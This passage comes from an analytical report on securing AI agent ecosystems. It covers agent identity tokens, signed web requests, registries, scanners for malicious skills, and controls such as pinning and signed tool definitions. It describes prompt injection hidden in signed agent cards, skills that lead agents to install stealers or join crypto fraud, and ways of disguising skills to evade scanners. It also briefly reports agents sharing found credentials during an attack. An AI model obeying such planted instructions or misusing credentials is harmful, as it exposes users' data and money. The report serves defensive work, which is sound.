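4. The server issues a signed token that names the user as the subject and the agent as the actor. The token also states what the agent may do, which service it may use and when the permission ends.
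5. The service checks the token with the server's public key and records both names.

The agent can have fewer permissions than the user. A calendar service might let the agent read the user's appointments but not delete them, although the user can do both.

An ordinary token works for anyone who copies it. During the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI's agents found working credentials and shared access information with one another, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. Demonstrating Proof-of-Possession (DPoP) ties a token to a private key, which the agent uses to sign each request. A thief who copies only the token can't use it, though one who controls the agent's machine may be able to use the key too.

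Delegation becomes harder when one agent hands work to a second, which calls a third. The last service must be able to identify whose request it is carrying out, and each agent should pass on only the authority the next one needs. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a specification in development, as one attempt to carry this information along the chain. Attribit ID says the OAuth draft makes every step attributable, but WorkOS, which sells identity software, reports that NIST treats long chains as an open question.

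A2A 1.0 also lets an agent pause a task when it needs more authority. Ghumare explains that the new credential should reach the agent through a separate channel, because if it were sent in the messages, every agent in the chain could read it. The agent can't assume that a credential for one step covers later steps.

Asking the user to approve every request may be an unreliable safeguard. NIST warns that people who see too many requests start to approve them without thinking. Attackers already exploit this habit by sending login prompts until the victim accepts one.

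### Signed web requests

A public website and the agents that visit it share no identity server. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard for this situation. The agent's operator publishes its public keys at a web address, which becomes the agent's identifier. The agent signs each request and includes the address. When a site first receives the address, it downloads the keys, checks the signature and keeps a copy of the keys for later requests.

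The scanners that GreyNoise observed could still copy the name of a well-known crawler, but they couldn't sign with its operator's private key. Signatures help a site only if the real crawler signs its requests and the site knows to expect a signature. According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature proves only that someone who holds a key published at that address signed certain parts of the request. It doesn't establish who runs the agent, whether it is harmless or whether it has permission to do what it asks.

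At a minimum, the agent's signature covers the site's name, the agent's key address and an expiry time, which the draft recommends setting no more than 24 hours ahead. If the agent signs only these parts, anyone who observes the request could reuse its signature on a different request to the same site until the signature expires. Agents can prevent this by also signing the page address and the content, but the draft doesn't require them to. Cloudflare, which already checks these signatures for its customers, recommends an expiry time of about one minute, according to the blog post *web-bot-auth*.

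A site also has to record which address each key came from. If it stores all keys in one list and looks them up by key alone, an attacker can impersonate a famous company. He publishes a key at his own address and lets the site store it. He then signs a request with that key but gives the company's address. The site finds the key, confirms the signature and attributes the request to the company. The company can't detect this because the site never contacts the company's server.

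Web Bot Auth is still a draft. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, adopted it, and the group's first version of the draft dates from September 2026. According to *web-bot-auth*, the group had aimed to submit its standards for approval by the end of April.

### Directories

A directory can connect names with addresses and keys so that clients don't have to collect them one by one. A2A 1.0 has no standard directory, and Ghumare says companies with many agents have to build or buy their own. The Agent Name Service, a 2025 proposal modelled on the internet's Domain Name System, would let a client look up an agent's name and receive its address and certificate. The client would check the answer with a root key it already trusts. The client's knowledge of the operator depends on what the directory checked at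 registration. Proof that someone controls a domain is much weaker than proof that a particular registered company controls it.

Proposals differ in how much power they give a directory. The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) is a draft companion to Web Bot Auth. Its registry lists only the addresses where agents publish their keys, so a site gets the keys directly from the agent's operator. Whoever runs the registry can't replace an agent's key, but could leave out an honest agent or include an impostor.

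IETF's *A2A Trust* (2026) instead describes a registry that issues certificates to A2A agents. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that doesn't imply the IETF's approval. The draft warns about a certificate field that lets the holder issue more certificates. If the registry set it by mistake, an agent could create other agents and certify them without asking the registry. Every signature would still be valid, so clients would have no obvious sign of a problem.

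### Checking a payment processor's card

Suppose a shop's ordering agent receives a card in the name of Harbour Pay, a fictional payment processor the shop already uses. The shop's host should make the first four checks below in ordinary code before any language model reads the card. Harbour Pay makes the last two when the ordering agent contacts it.

| Check | Key needed | Where the key comes from |
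|---|---|---|
| Did the card come from the domain it names? | Root keys of certificate authorities | The operating system or browser supplier |
| Is the card exactly as Harbour Pay signed it? | Harbour Pay's public card-signing key | The shop's contract, or a key address on the domain named there |
| Is this the processor the shop agreed to use? | None | The shop's list of approved suppliers and their domains |
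| Does the payment address in the card belong to Harbour Pay? | Root keys of certificate authorities | The operating system or browser supplier, plus the supplier list |
| May the ordering agent act for this customer? | The authorisation server's public key | The server's key address, which Harbour Pay recorded when it accepted the shop as a client |
| Did the ordering agent send this request? | The agent's public key | The request itself, checked against the key's fingerprint in the token |

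A signed mandate could then limit the amount and the payee.

Suppose an attacker registers a domain that differs from Harbour Pay's by one letter. He gets a certificate for it, creates a signing key and publishes a copy of Harbour Pay's card with his own payment address. The card comes from the domain it names, and its signature is valid. If the host accepts the key address in the card, it will send the customer's details to the attacker. The supplier list prevents this because it contains Harbour Pay's real domain.

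The list can't protect the shop from a dishonest processor that the shop has approved. Every check in the table would correctly pass. The shop would need other evidence, such as a licence, an audit or a record of past payments, and a limit on how much it could lose before noticing a problem.

A signed card can also contain a prompt injection. An employee of Harbour Pay, or an intruder who could edit the card before it is published, might add an instruction telling the model to send the customer's order history with every payment. Because the signature covers the whole description, checking it confirms only that the instruction has not changed since it was signed. The signature could help the attack if a developer assumes that signed text is safe to put in the model's standing instructions.

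Ghumare advises developers to treat every card as untrusted input. For a known supplier, the host can take the payment address and login method from the card and never show the description to the model. This is harder when the agent has to choose among unfamiliar agents, because it compares them by their descriptions.

### Objections to identity systems

Whoever runs a directory can decide which agents others will find or trust. That operator might exclude a competitor or obey a government's order to remove an agent, and an intruder could change many entries at once. If the directory goes offline, its clients may be unable to check any agent. Web Bot Auth avoids some of these problems by having each agent's operator publish its own keys. But large intermediaries check signatures for many websites, so their policies could still determine whether an agent can use much of the web.

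Meunier and Major require sites to keep their stored copies of an operator's keys when the address that publishes them stops responding, since otherwise one failed server could lock the operator's agents out of every site at once. But storing keys also gives thieves more time to use a stolen key, because Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke it. The operator can remove the key from its published list, but a site may accept it until the site's own copy expires, which takes a day in the draft's example. A shorter storage time would give thieves less time but make outages more damaging.

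Mandatory identity would also reduce privacy. Meunier and Major acknowledge that their protocol reduces anonymity, and they advise operators to use keys that represent a company or service instead of an individual. They also say that a missing signature is not evidence of bad behaviour, but websites can still choose to block unsigned requests. If most large sites did so, signatures would be compulsory in practice, and a researcher or journalist who wanted to use an agent anonymously would be shut out of those sites.

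The effect on small developers is less clear. Signing is probably easier for them than publishing a list of internet addresses, as they do now, since a dedicated block of addresses is expensive and requires specialist knowledge. Recognition is likely to be a greater obstacle, because a new developer's domain won't be on anyone's approved list, even if its signature is valid. Sites could help by letting unknown agents read public pages and requiring strong proof only when an agent tries to spend money or see private data.

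Identities that are easy to create are a problem for any system open to newcomers. If a site blocks an operator's address, the operator can set up another. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognise them. A signature is useful to a site because it connects today's request with the same operator's earlier behaviour. The site can give a new identity little access and increase it over time, so an attacker who keeps changing identities never gains much access. A patient attacker can still earn the site's trust and then abuse it, as in a rug pull.

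Even an honest agent's history can become misleading. The Kantara Initiative, an industry group that works on digital identity, warns of "identity drift", in which an agent gains new abilities while others continue to trust it as before. Kantara had planned to extend its framework for human identity risks to agents, but decided that agents needed a separate one, partly because someone can copy an agent many times and an agent may exist for only a few seconds.

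### Proposals and adoption in 2026

In February 2026, NIST published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It proposed a laboratory demonstration of agent identity in companies, using products already on the market (Hogan Lovells, *Shaping the future of AI security*). The paper received more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). Later that month, on 17 February, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, whose aims include research on agent identity, according to the consultancy IDMWORKS.

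The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST that users and agents expect more detailed control than current identity systems provide. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse.

On 27 October, NIST published ten design principles in Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. Under these principles, every agent should have its own identity, distinct from its user's and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, with people involved when the stakes are high. The rules on what an agent may do should be separate from the model's decisions about what to attempt, and the agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions.

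As with AP2's checks, because the rules are separate from the decisions, a model following a malicious instruction can request more access but can't grant it. But if the agent already has permission to send the data, the code may allow a harmful request. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully satisfy all ten principles, and it plans a practical guide based on its demonstrations.

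Methods for identifying consumer agents are less developed than those for company agents. A company can register its own agents, but a shop has little control over the agents its customers use, and may not be able to tell an agent from a person if the customer has shared her password. The FIDO Alliance is working on agent credentials that would be tied to users' identities, but NIST describes this work as in its early phases.

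Most evidence of adoption concerns which software supports these mechanisms, not how many agents use them. A2A's Python and JavaScript development kits, the latter of which reached version 1.0 on 22 July 2026, can sign cards and check signatures, but developers have to turn both features on. Public agent cards of any kind were rare in Lane's July search, so a client would seldom have encountered a signed one.

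## What scanning catches and what it misses

A signature doesn't show that a listing is safe, so registries also scan what publishers submit. Most published test results are for scanners that check skills.

### Three kinds of check

One of the malicious skills that Etteib and colleagues found in public marketplaces claimed to back up credentials securely but uploaded the user's private key files. Three kinds of scanner could examine such a skill.

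A pattern scanner searches the files for known malware and for text or code that often appears in attacks, such as a command that downloads a program and runs it. It can finish in under a second. In the backup skill, it might find a reference to key files near an upload command. But a legitimate backup tool could contain both, and the match doesn't show whether the user would want the upload. An attacker can also rewrite a command so that it doesn't match any of the scanner's patterns.

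A language model can read the skill and compare its stated purpose with what its files do. It might detect that the upload goes to an address unrelated to the user's storage. It can also spot harmful files that match no known malware. Google Cloud gives the example of a project configuration file that would download and run hidden code when a developer opened the folder. VirusTotal's Code Insight, which uses a language model, flagged the file because of what its settings would do, and a human analyst confirmed that it was malicious.

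A model can still overlook a few harmful lines in a long, otherwise legitimate document. When Etteib and colleagues gave a model the full text of 82 disguised malicious skills, it flagged 37. They then used a much smaller model to pick out the five passages in each skill most likely to influence an agent. Given only those passages, the first model flagged 68.

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which an agent runs the skill while other software records which files it opens, which programs it starts and where it sends data. It could detect the upload of the key files even if the skill's description made the upload sound innocent, but only if the upload happened during the test. A skill that attacks only on a Mac, or only after a week, may do nothing suspicious in a short test on Linux.

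None of these checks covers changes that someone makes afterwards, such as the replaced web page behind the AIR skill that Constantin described.

### ClawHub's screening after ClawHavoc

PCQuest's *AI agent skills are quietly becoming a major security risk* describes the VirusTotal scanning that ClawHub introduced in February 2026. ClawHub calculates a fingerprint of each package and looks it up in VirusTotal's database. If there is no verdict, VirusTotal scans the whole package, and Code Insight examines what it does. ClawHub approves harmless skills, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. According to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*, ClawHub also rescans every active skill daily, which helps when VirusTotal can detect malware that it missed before.

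ClawHub also introduced its own automated review, ClawScan. It uses a language model to weigh the scanners' results and information about the skill's origin, then classifies the skill as clean, suspicious or malicious.

Unit 42 studied ClawHub from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills that users could still download.

| Skill | What it did | Scan result |
|---|---|---|
| TradingView assistant for Mac | Sent the agent to an outside page with instructions that installed a data stealer | Passed |
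| Second TradingView assistant, same publisher | The same | No verdict |
| omnicogg | Installed Atomic Stealer | VirusTotal found nothing; ClawScan's review was unfinished |
| money-radar | Gave financial advice that earned its publisher commission | Not blocked |
| letssendit | Recruited agents into a cryptocurrency scheme | Not blocked |

The TradingView skills damage ClawHub's case the most. Their publisher uploaded them on 17 May, more than three months after researchers exposed ClawHavoc, and they used the same kind of false prerequisite. Only the malware and the server were new. The omnicogg skill had a file padded to more than 22 megabytes, and many scanners skip very large files. The security company JFrog had publicly reported this skill in March, but users could still download it in mid-May, so ClawHub had also failed to act on a public warning.

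The other two skills made money for their publishers without installing malware. Whenever a user asked money-radar a financial question, it fetched a list of about 60 products from the publisher's site and told the agent to use the referral links in it. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time by editing the list. A sandbox would have recorded only an ordinary web request.

The letssendit skill had agents send cryptocurrency to its operator's wallet. Once enough agents had joined, the operator would buy a new token at the lowest price before giving the agents any. When the token went on public sale, outsiders could mistake the agents' activity for real demand, and the operator could sell to them at a profit. Unit 42 calls this financial fraud but does not say how many agents joined or how much anyone lost. To catch it, a scanner would have to understand the financial scheme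 as well as the code.

OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. The five cases don't give a failure rate, because Unit 42 does not say how many malicious skills ClawHub had blocked. Two of the skills were available while a verdict was missing or a review was unfinished. ClawHub could close that gap without improving its scanners, by holding each upload until its checks are complete.

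### How often scanners disagree

Koc and colleagues compared three scanners on the 67,453 skills in ClawHub at the end of May. VirusTotal runs about 70 antivirus engines and looks mainly for known malware. A second scanner applies pattern rules to code and text. NVIDIA's SkillSpector combines rules with a language model and looks for broader risks, such as a skill that requests more authority than it needs.

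Together, the three scanners flagged 35,600 skills, more than half the registry. Of those, 82% were flagged by only one scanner and 468 by all three. The overlap between any two scanners was at most 10.4% of the skills that either flagged, only slightly more than chance would produce.

The table shows how often each scanner flagged the skills in each of ClawScan's verdict groups.

| ClawScan verdict | Skills | VirusTotal | Pattern rules | SkillSpector | No scanner |
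|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

SkillSpector flagged clean skills nearly five times as often as malicious ones. This makes more sense given that its warnings are about risk, not the publisher's intent. For example, one skill openly copies the user's meeting notes to her computer through her logged-in session. SkillSpector gave it the maximum risk score and ClawScan classified it as clean, and both results are reasonable.

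A registry can't combine these scanners with a simple rule. Blocking every skill that any scanner flagged would remove more than half its listings. Blocking only those that all three flagged would let through at least 192 of the 206 skills that ClawScan judged malicious.

The study measures disagreement and can't establish which scanner was right. A language model produced the ClawScan verdicts after receiving the scanners' results, so the high figure for VirusTotal may partly reflect how much weight the model gave it. Koc and colleagues acknowledge that people have not yet checked the disputed cases.

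Attackers also design skills to get past the checks. In October, VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) followed up the company's analysis of 35,878 submitted skills, which is the sample size rather than the number of malicious skills.

### What happens when attackers disguise a skill

Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology tested how well scanners detect malicious skills that have been deliberately disguised. *Cloak and Detonate* describes SkillCloak, a program that changes a malicious skill's appearance but not its behaviour. The researchers applied it to 1,613 real malicious skills from a ClawHub archive and tested the results on eight scanners, limiting two of them to 100 skills to save money.

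SkillCloak's milder method rewrites suspicious text in equivalent forms. More than 80% of the skills rewritten this way passed most of the pattern scanners, and 96% passed Cisco's, which can combine rules with a language model. The stronger method hides the harmful part from scanners until an agent uses the skill. Skills disguised this way passed each scanner more than 90% of the time. Each rate covers only skills that the same scanner had flagged before they were disguised.

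The researchers could read the scanners' rules, as a real attacker could, because all the scanners they tested are open source. They did not test VirusTotal or ClawScan. They also checked whether disguise makes a skill less useful by running disguised skills on a benchmark of 87 ordinary tasks, using Codex and Claude Code, and found no measurable loss. Poor performance would therefore not alert a user to a disguised skill.

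The same team built a sandbox called SkillDetonate. When a skill tries to read a sensitive file, the sandbox supplies a marker instead of the real secret and tracks it through files, programs and the agent's own text. It raises an alarm if the marked data goes to an unapproved address, or if the skill writes outside its permitted folders or installs software from an untrusted source. If the skill creates new instructions while running, the sandbox has the agent carry those out too, so content hidden from a scanner still gets tested.

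SkillDetonate caught 97% of attacks in a synthetic benchmark, with about 2% false alarms. It caught 87% of real malicious skills. The next table compares its results on 622 real skills with those of a Cisco pattern scanner and a language model asked whether each skill was malicious.

| Check | Original | Rewritten | Hidden until use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco pattern scanner | 98.6% | 10.1% | 9.6% |
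| Language model | 84.1% | 79.4% | 56.6% |
| SkillDetonate | 87.6% | 83.8% | 90.5% |

The pattern scanner performed best of the three until the attacker used rewriting to evade it. The researchers had tuned the rewriting against Cisco's scanner, so other pattern scanners might not do as badly. A registry could also refuse packages that hide their contents, since honest authors have little reason to do that.

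Most of SkillDetonate's misses occurred because the sandboxed agent read the malicious instruction but did not carry it out. The skill then looked harmless, although a more obedient agent on a user's computer might have followed the instruction. A registry could reduce this problem by running each skill with several agents.

The real-world detection rate also leaves out 81 skills whose attacks the researchers could not reproduce in a single Linux sandbox. If those counted as misses, the rate for undisguised skills would fall from 88% to about 78%.

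A trial took about 153 seconds per skill, compared with 21 for Cisco's scanner. That is practical for new uploads, but retesting every skill on ClawHub each day, as the registry does with VirusTotal, would require about 120 sandboxes running continuously.

### What a 2% false-alarm rate means in practice

Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* (2026) describes SkillDetonate's false-alarm rate as low enough for a check that runs once at installation. Whether that is true depends on the base rate, the share of listings that are malicious before scanning.

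Suppose a registry has 10,000 listings and 1% are malicious. A scanner that catches 97% of them raises 97 correct alerts and misses three. The other 9,900 listings are honest, and a 2% false-alarm rate produces 198 false alerts. Only 97 of the 295 alerts, or 33%, are correct. The general formula is:

share of alerts that are correct = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of listings that are malicious, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. The table repeats the calculation for roughly the lowest share in the published counts and for 12%, which is close to the share in Koi's first audit of ClawHub.

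| Malicious share | Correct alerts | Missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 10 | Fewer than 1 | 200 | 5% |
| 1% | 97 | 3 | 198 | 33% |
| 12% | 1,164 | 36 | 176 | 87% |

The number of false alerts hardly changes, because it depends on the number of honest listings, which is in the thousands in both cases. If 12% of listings are malicious, a registry could reasonably block every flagged listing and let publishers appeal afterwards, though it would still block 176 honest ones. If 1% are malicious, automatic blocking would hit two honest listings for every malicious one, so a person should check each alert before the registry punishes anyone. At 20 minutes per check, the 295 alerts would take about 98 hours, two-thirds of it spent on honest listings.

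The 2% figure is uncertain because it comes from three false alarms in 150 tests of harmless synthetic skills. That result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. At 5%, the registry with 1% malicious listings would get 495 false alerts, and one alert in six would be correct. Ji and colleagues did not measure false alarms on honest skills from a real marketplace.

Human review doesn't always establish whether a flagged skill is harmful either. In the study by Etteib and colleagues, two reviewers with computer security experience examined 359 flagged skills and could not agree on 121 of them. The study's published precision of 83% excludes those cases and 80 offensive security tools. If all the disputed skills were harmless, precision would be 47%.

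A second scanner can help reviewers decide which skills to check first. Etteib and colleagues used two methods, one that scanned the whole skill and one that scanned only selected passages. Of the 133 skills that both methods flagged, three were false alarms. But 72 of the 131 confirmed malicious skills were caught by only one method, so a registry that ignored skills flagged by just one would have missed more than half.

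### How newer detectors perform on unfamiliar skills

A detector's published score depends heavily on the skills used to test it. Cisco's pattern scanner caught 98.6% of the undisguised real malicious skills in the SkillDetonate study. In *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026), the same product in its pattern-only mode caught 7% of another set of real malicious skills. The settings may have differed, but the samples probably explain much of the gap. The first set came mostly from two accounts that used similar false prerequisites, so a few good rules could catch nearly all of it.

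SkillLite, the detector in that study, uses ordinary software to collect evidence from a package and a small language model to judge whether the skill's purpose justifies its behaviour. Its developers compared it with other scanners on MalSkillBench and on a set of skills from public registries, of which 157 were confirmed malicious and 299 were benign. The last column applies the formula above to the results on the registry skills.

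| Scanner | Caught in MalSkillBench | Caught in registry skills | False alarms in registry skills | Correct alerts if 1% are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, patterns only | 26% | 7% | 4% | 2% |
| Cisco with a language model | 91% | 82% | 26% | 3% |
| NVIDIA SkillSpector with a language model | 64% | 21% | 21% | 1% |
| SkillWard | 61% | 7% | 0.3% | 19% |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | 91% | 87% | 17% | 5% |
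| SkillLite | 87% | 74% | 5% | 13% |

On the registry skills, SkillSpector flagged malicious and honest skills at the same rate, so its alerts did not help tell them apart. SkillWard missed 93% of the attacks, and its 19%, which looks best, is based on a single false alarm. SkillLite offers the best balance in this test, but its own developers ran the test and gave the competing scanners small, cheap language models. Those scanners might do better with stronger ones.

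The most demanding test holds back whole sources of skills from training, so the detector runs on a collection unlike any it has learned from. In *SkillScreen*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to score a skill's main instruction file. They tested it on new kinds of attack from familiar sources, then on skills from three sources absent from its training.

| Detector | New attacks: caught | New attacks: false alarms | New sources: caught | New sources: false alarms |
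|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillScreen | 95.6% | 3.3% | 97.3% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.1% | 0.7% | 42.8% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.5 with eight examples | 87.9% | 2.5% | 60.4% | 2.2% |
| SkillSpector | 10.5% | 0.7% | 1.3% | 1.8% |

SkillScreen recognised new attacks well but mistook many unfamiliar harmless skills for attacks. In a registry of 10,000 listings, of which 1% are malicious, its results on new sources would mean 97 correct alerts and more than 3,500 false ones. GPT-5.5 had the opposite problem and missed much more malware from new sources.

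One of the new sources helps to explain SkillScreen's false alarms. Its harmful and harmless skills came from the same template and differed only in their commands. SkillScreen flagged all 90 of each, which suggests that it was reacting to the style of the text. GPT-5.5 flagged none of the harmless ones. Such uniform skills are unusual, so 36% may be too pessimistic for a typical registry. But SkillScreen also flagged 17% to 30% of the 455 honest skills from the other new source, which describe security tools.

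Huang and colleagues present SkillScreen as a way to choose skills for human review, not as an alarm. When they set it to catch 99% of attacks from familiar sources, it also flagged about 21% of benign skills. They calculate that, at this setting, 34% of its alerts would be correct if 10% of skills were malicious, and 4.5% if 1% were. SkillScreen also reads only a skill's main file, which attackers can exploit. When the researchers moved the commands in 200 malicious skills to a separate script and made the remaining text neutral, detection at the normal setting fell from 96.6% to 67.5%.

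A registry can estimate the false-alarm rate of any of these detectors before using it, by running it on a few hundred of the registry's own listings that reviewers have already cleared. The detection rate is much harder to estimate, because nobody knows how many malicious listings the earlier checks missed. Etteib and colleagues tested two methods in their marketplace study, and the one that read selected passages caught 83% of the confirmed malicious skills. But that total included only skills that at least one of the two methods had flagged. The same method caught 52% in their laboratory test, where they had planted the attacks and knew the total.

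## Signing, pinning and limiting permissions

A company that relies only on scanners will probably install a harmful tool eventually. Several other controls don't depend on a scanner detecting a malicious listing. Signing shows who published a tool, pinning keeps the user on the version she approved, and permission limits restrict what the tool can reach while it runs. A tool can also be removed once someone discovers that it is harmful.

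### Verified names

The official MCP Registry puts the publisher's account or domain into each server's name. Someone who logs in with the GitHub account "alice" can publish only under names that begin with "io.github.alice/". A company can use its domain in reverse order, so the owner of example.com gets names that begin with "com.example". According to Model Context Protocol, the owner creates a pair of keys and publishes the public key in the domain's DNS records, which normally only the owner can edit, or in a file at a fixed address on the domain's website. When the owner logs in, their software signs a timestamp with the private key, and the registry checks the signature against the published key.

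Only the owners of a GitHub organisation can publish under its name. Previously, any member could publish, and so could have overwritten the organisation's servers.

The registry also has to connect the server's name to the software that users will download. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types* says that most packages must contain the matching server name, which on npm goes in the package's settings file. An attacker can't list a well-known package under their own server's name because they can't edit the package to add that name.

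These checks would have kept the fake Postmark server from appearing under Postmark's domain. But its developer could have listed it under his own GitHub name, followed by "postmark-mcp", and a hurried user might have read only the last part.

*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) warns that the registry may give users a false sense of security, because publishers have to prove ownership but nobody reviews their code. When the paper was written, Slack had no official MCP server, but PyPI had two unofficial packages, slack-mcp-server and slack-mcp-server-v2. A verified name would show users that neither came from Slack's domain, if they knew to check.

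### Provenance records

A provenance record is a signed statement, usually from an automated build service, that identifies the source code and build process used to produce a file. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a common framework for these records. A host that required a provenance record could have rejected SmartLoader's fake Oura server if the attackers had added the malware to the download by hand. To get a valid record, they would have had to put the malware through the build process, where a reviewer would have had a better chance of finding it.

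Malware can come with a valid provenance record. In May 2026, attackers got into the automated build process of TanStack, a family of web-development libraries, and published 84 malicious files across 42 packages within six minutes. Unit 42 says the attackers needed no stolen credential and that these were the first malicious npm packages with valid SLSA provenance. A check of the packages' origin would have passed because they came from TanStack's own build process.

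### Company allow-lists

A company can limit its staff to listings it has reviewed, for example by running a private registry. Stacklok, a software company, offers a curated registry of this kind through its ToolHive project. The approved list should name exact versions, since approving a name alone would also cover a later malicious update.

Pandey and colleagues suggest that reviewers decide which listings to examine most closely by looking for dangerous combinations of capabilities. Of the 6,309 skill listings they scanned, 397 could both reach credentials and send data over the network. By another measure, 628 combined access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out, which is still few enough for people to read by hand.

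A check for malicious intent would miss most of the skills with a lot of authority. At the two highest levels of exposure, 1,306 listings were judged benign and 315 suspicious or malicious. The share of ClawHub listings that carried some risk was also higher in the most downloaded group (69.6%) than in the least downloaded (62.4%), presumably because popular skills do more.

### Pinning the approved version

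A version number is only a label the publisher chooses. A host can pin a file more reliably by storing its cryptographic hash, the kind of fingerprint described earlier, and rejecting any file that doesn't match.

The official registry requires a hash for MCPB files, which are packages that users download from GitHub or GitLab. The registry doesn't check the hash, but clients do before they install the file. For container images, which bundle a program with the software it needs, a publisher can supply either a tag such as "1.0.0" or a hash. The image's owner can usually move a tag to different contents. According to Model Context Protocol, nobody can edit a version's registry entry after publication, but an entry with a movable tag could still deliver new software.

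A pin also covers only the files that were hashed. In September 2025, an attacker used one npm maintainer's account to publish malicious versions of 18 packages, which together had more than two billion downloads a week. Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* notes that MCP's official TypeScript development kit depended on them indirectly. Any server built with the kit could therefore have been exposed, even if its own code had not changed.

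Pinning the server might not have helped, because npx also downloads the server's dependencies. The attacker had published the malware as a patch release, which even a narrow version range would include. Every dependency needs to be pinned to an exact version. Few skill authors do this. Pandey and colleagues found at least one unpinned dependency in 2,830 of the 2,871 listings with dependencies.

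As the Smithery and AIR cases showed, pinning can't control code on someone else's machine or a web page that a skill links to. A host can still check a remote server's tool descriptions for changes.

### The ETDI proposal

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes an Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, which adds signatures and version checks to MCP's tool definitions. The publisher signs a definition that contains the tool's name, description, parameters, version and required permissions. The client gets the publisher's public key from a trusted source, such as the host application or a key registry. It checks the signature before the user or the model sees the tool, then compares the definition with the one the user last approved.

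| What the client receives | What it does |
|---|---|
| A missing or invalid signature | Hides the tool, displays a warning or blocks it |
| A validly signed tool it has not seen before | Asks the user to approve it |
| The approved version with the same contents | Continues without asking |
| The approved version number with different contents | Records possible tampering and asks again |
| A newer version | Asks again |
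| An older version | Allows it, warns the user or blocks it, depending on local policy |

ETDI would prompt for approval of the update in Microsoft's invoice example, but someone would still have to notice the instruction to collect 30 invoices.

ETDI is weaker when only the server's code changes. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a "Daily Wallpaper" tool that starts searching the user's documents and uploading financial files while still labelled version 1.0. They suggest including a hash of the tool's API contract, which formally describes the requests it accepts and the replies it returns. But the tool could start stealing files without changing that contract, in which case ETDI would not detect the theft and another control would have to stop it. ETDI would probably have missed the extra line in postmark-mcp for the same reason.

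Bhatt and colleagues therefore add a second layer that checks each call against a policy. Separate software permits or refuses the call based on the tool's identity, the action, the file or service involved, and details such as the user's department and the time. It can also track which tools have called one another, so that a tool with few permissions can't reach sensitive data through a more powerful one. The check would help only if every access went through it. A program with direct access to the user's files could bypass it.

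ETDI is a design with prototype code. Bhatt and colleagues report no experiments, so it is unclear whether ETDI reduces attacks or how much time its checks add to each call.

### Waiting seven days

A company can also refuse to adopt a new release until it is seven days old, in the hope that someone else will discover any malware first. If a malicious release stays undetected for T days and the company waits D days, the period in which the company could install it is:

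days exposed = T − D, or zero if D is at least T

The Paperclip attacker's releases show both outcomes.

| Release in July 2026 | Time until discovery or removal | Exposure after a seven-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| First PyPI package, 13 July | Spotted in under two hours | None, if the company acts on the warning |
| Second PyPI package, 20 July | Spotted within an hour | None, if the company acts on the warning |
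| Malicious skills, 11 July | Removed after 22 days | 15 days |

A company that waited before installing either package would have had almost a week to learn of the discovery that Zenity Labs describes. It should still have checked for warnings when the delay ended, because PyPI recorded downloads of both packages until 26 July.

The seven-day delay would not have kept out the skills. They turned malicious on 11 July and stayed on skills.sh until 2 August, so the company could have installed them from 18 July. The company would also have to count the delay from the latest change to a skill. These skills were on the site by 5 July, so a delay counted from their first appearance would have ended by 12 July, one day after they turned malicious.

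If every company waited, fewer early users would be there to notice a problem. This matters less where researchers and scanners inspect new uploads, as they did with the PyPI packages. On a registry that nobody inspects closely, a malicious listing may go undetected throughout the waiting period.

The main drawback of the seven-day delay is that it also holds back security fixes. Errico and colleagues mention mcp-remote, a package with more than 437,000 downloads, which had a flaw that let a malicious server run commands on the user's machine. A company with a strict delay would have kept using the vulnerable version for a week after a fix came out, while attackers could study the fix to find the flaw. Stacklok's advice to pin versions but keep servers up to date involves the same conflict.

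An exception for urgent fixes would reduce the drawback of delaying updates. The exception should require a security advisory from a trusted source, since an attacker can describe any malicious release as a security fix. A longer delay might be reasonable for skills that contain only instructions, because they probably need urgent fixes less often than programs do. A 30-day delay would have kept out the malicious Paperclip skills.

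### What skills declare

A host can limit what a running tool does, but someone must first decide what the tool needs. Pandey and colleagues found that skills give little help with this. Of the 6,061 listings whose settings they could read, only 770 (12.7%) declared any tools in the pre-approval field described earlier, and most of those declarations did not match what the skill's files could do.

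| Declaration compared with the skill's files | Listings | Share of the 770 |
|---|---|---|
| Understates what the skill can do | 300 | 39% |
| Overstates it | 147 | 19% |
| Understates some capabilities and overstates others | 157 | 20% |
| Matches | 166 | 22% |

Skill authors most often left the ability to run commands or use the network out of their declarations. When the researchers ran the skills, 91 of those with declarations used at least one capability that the field can express, and 54 of the 91 used one that their authors had not declared.

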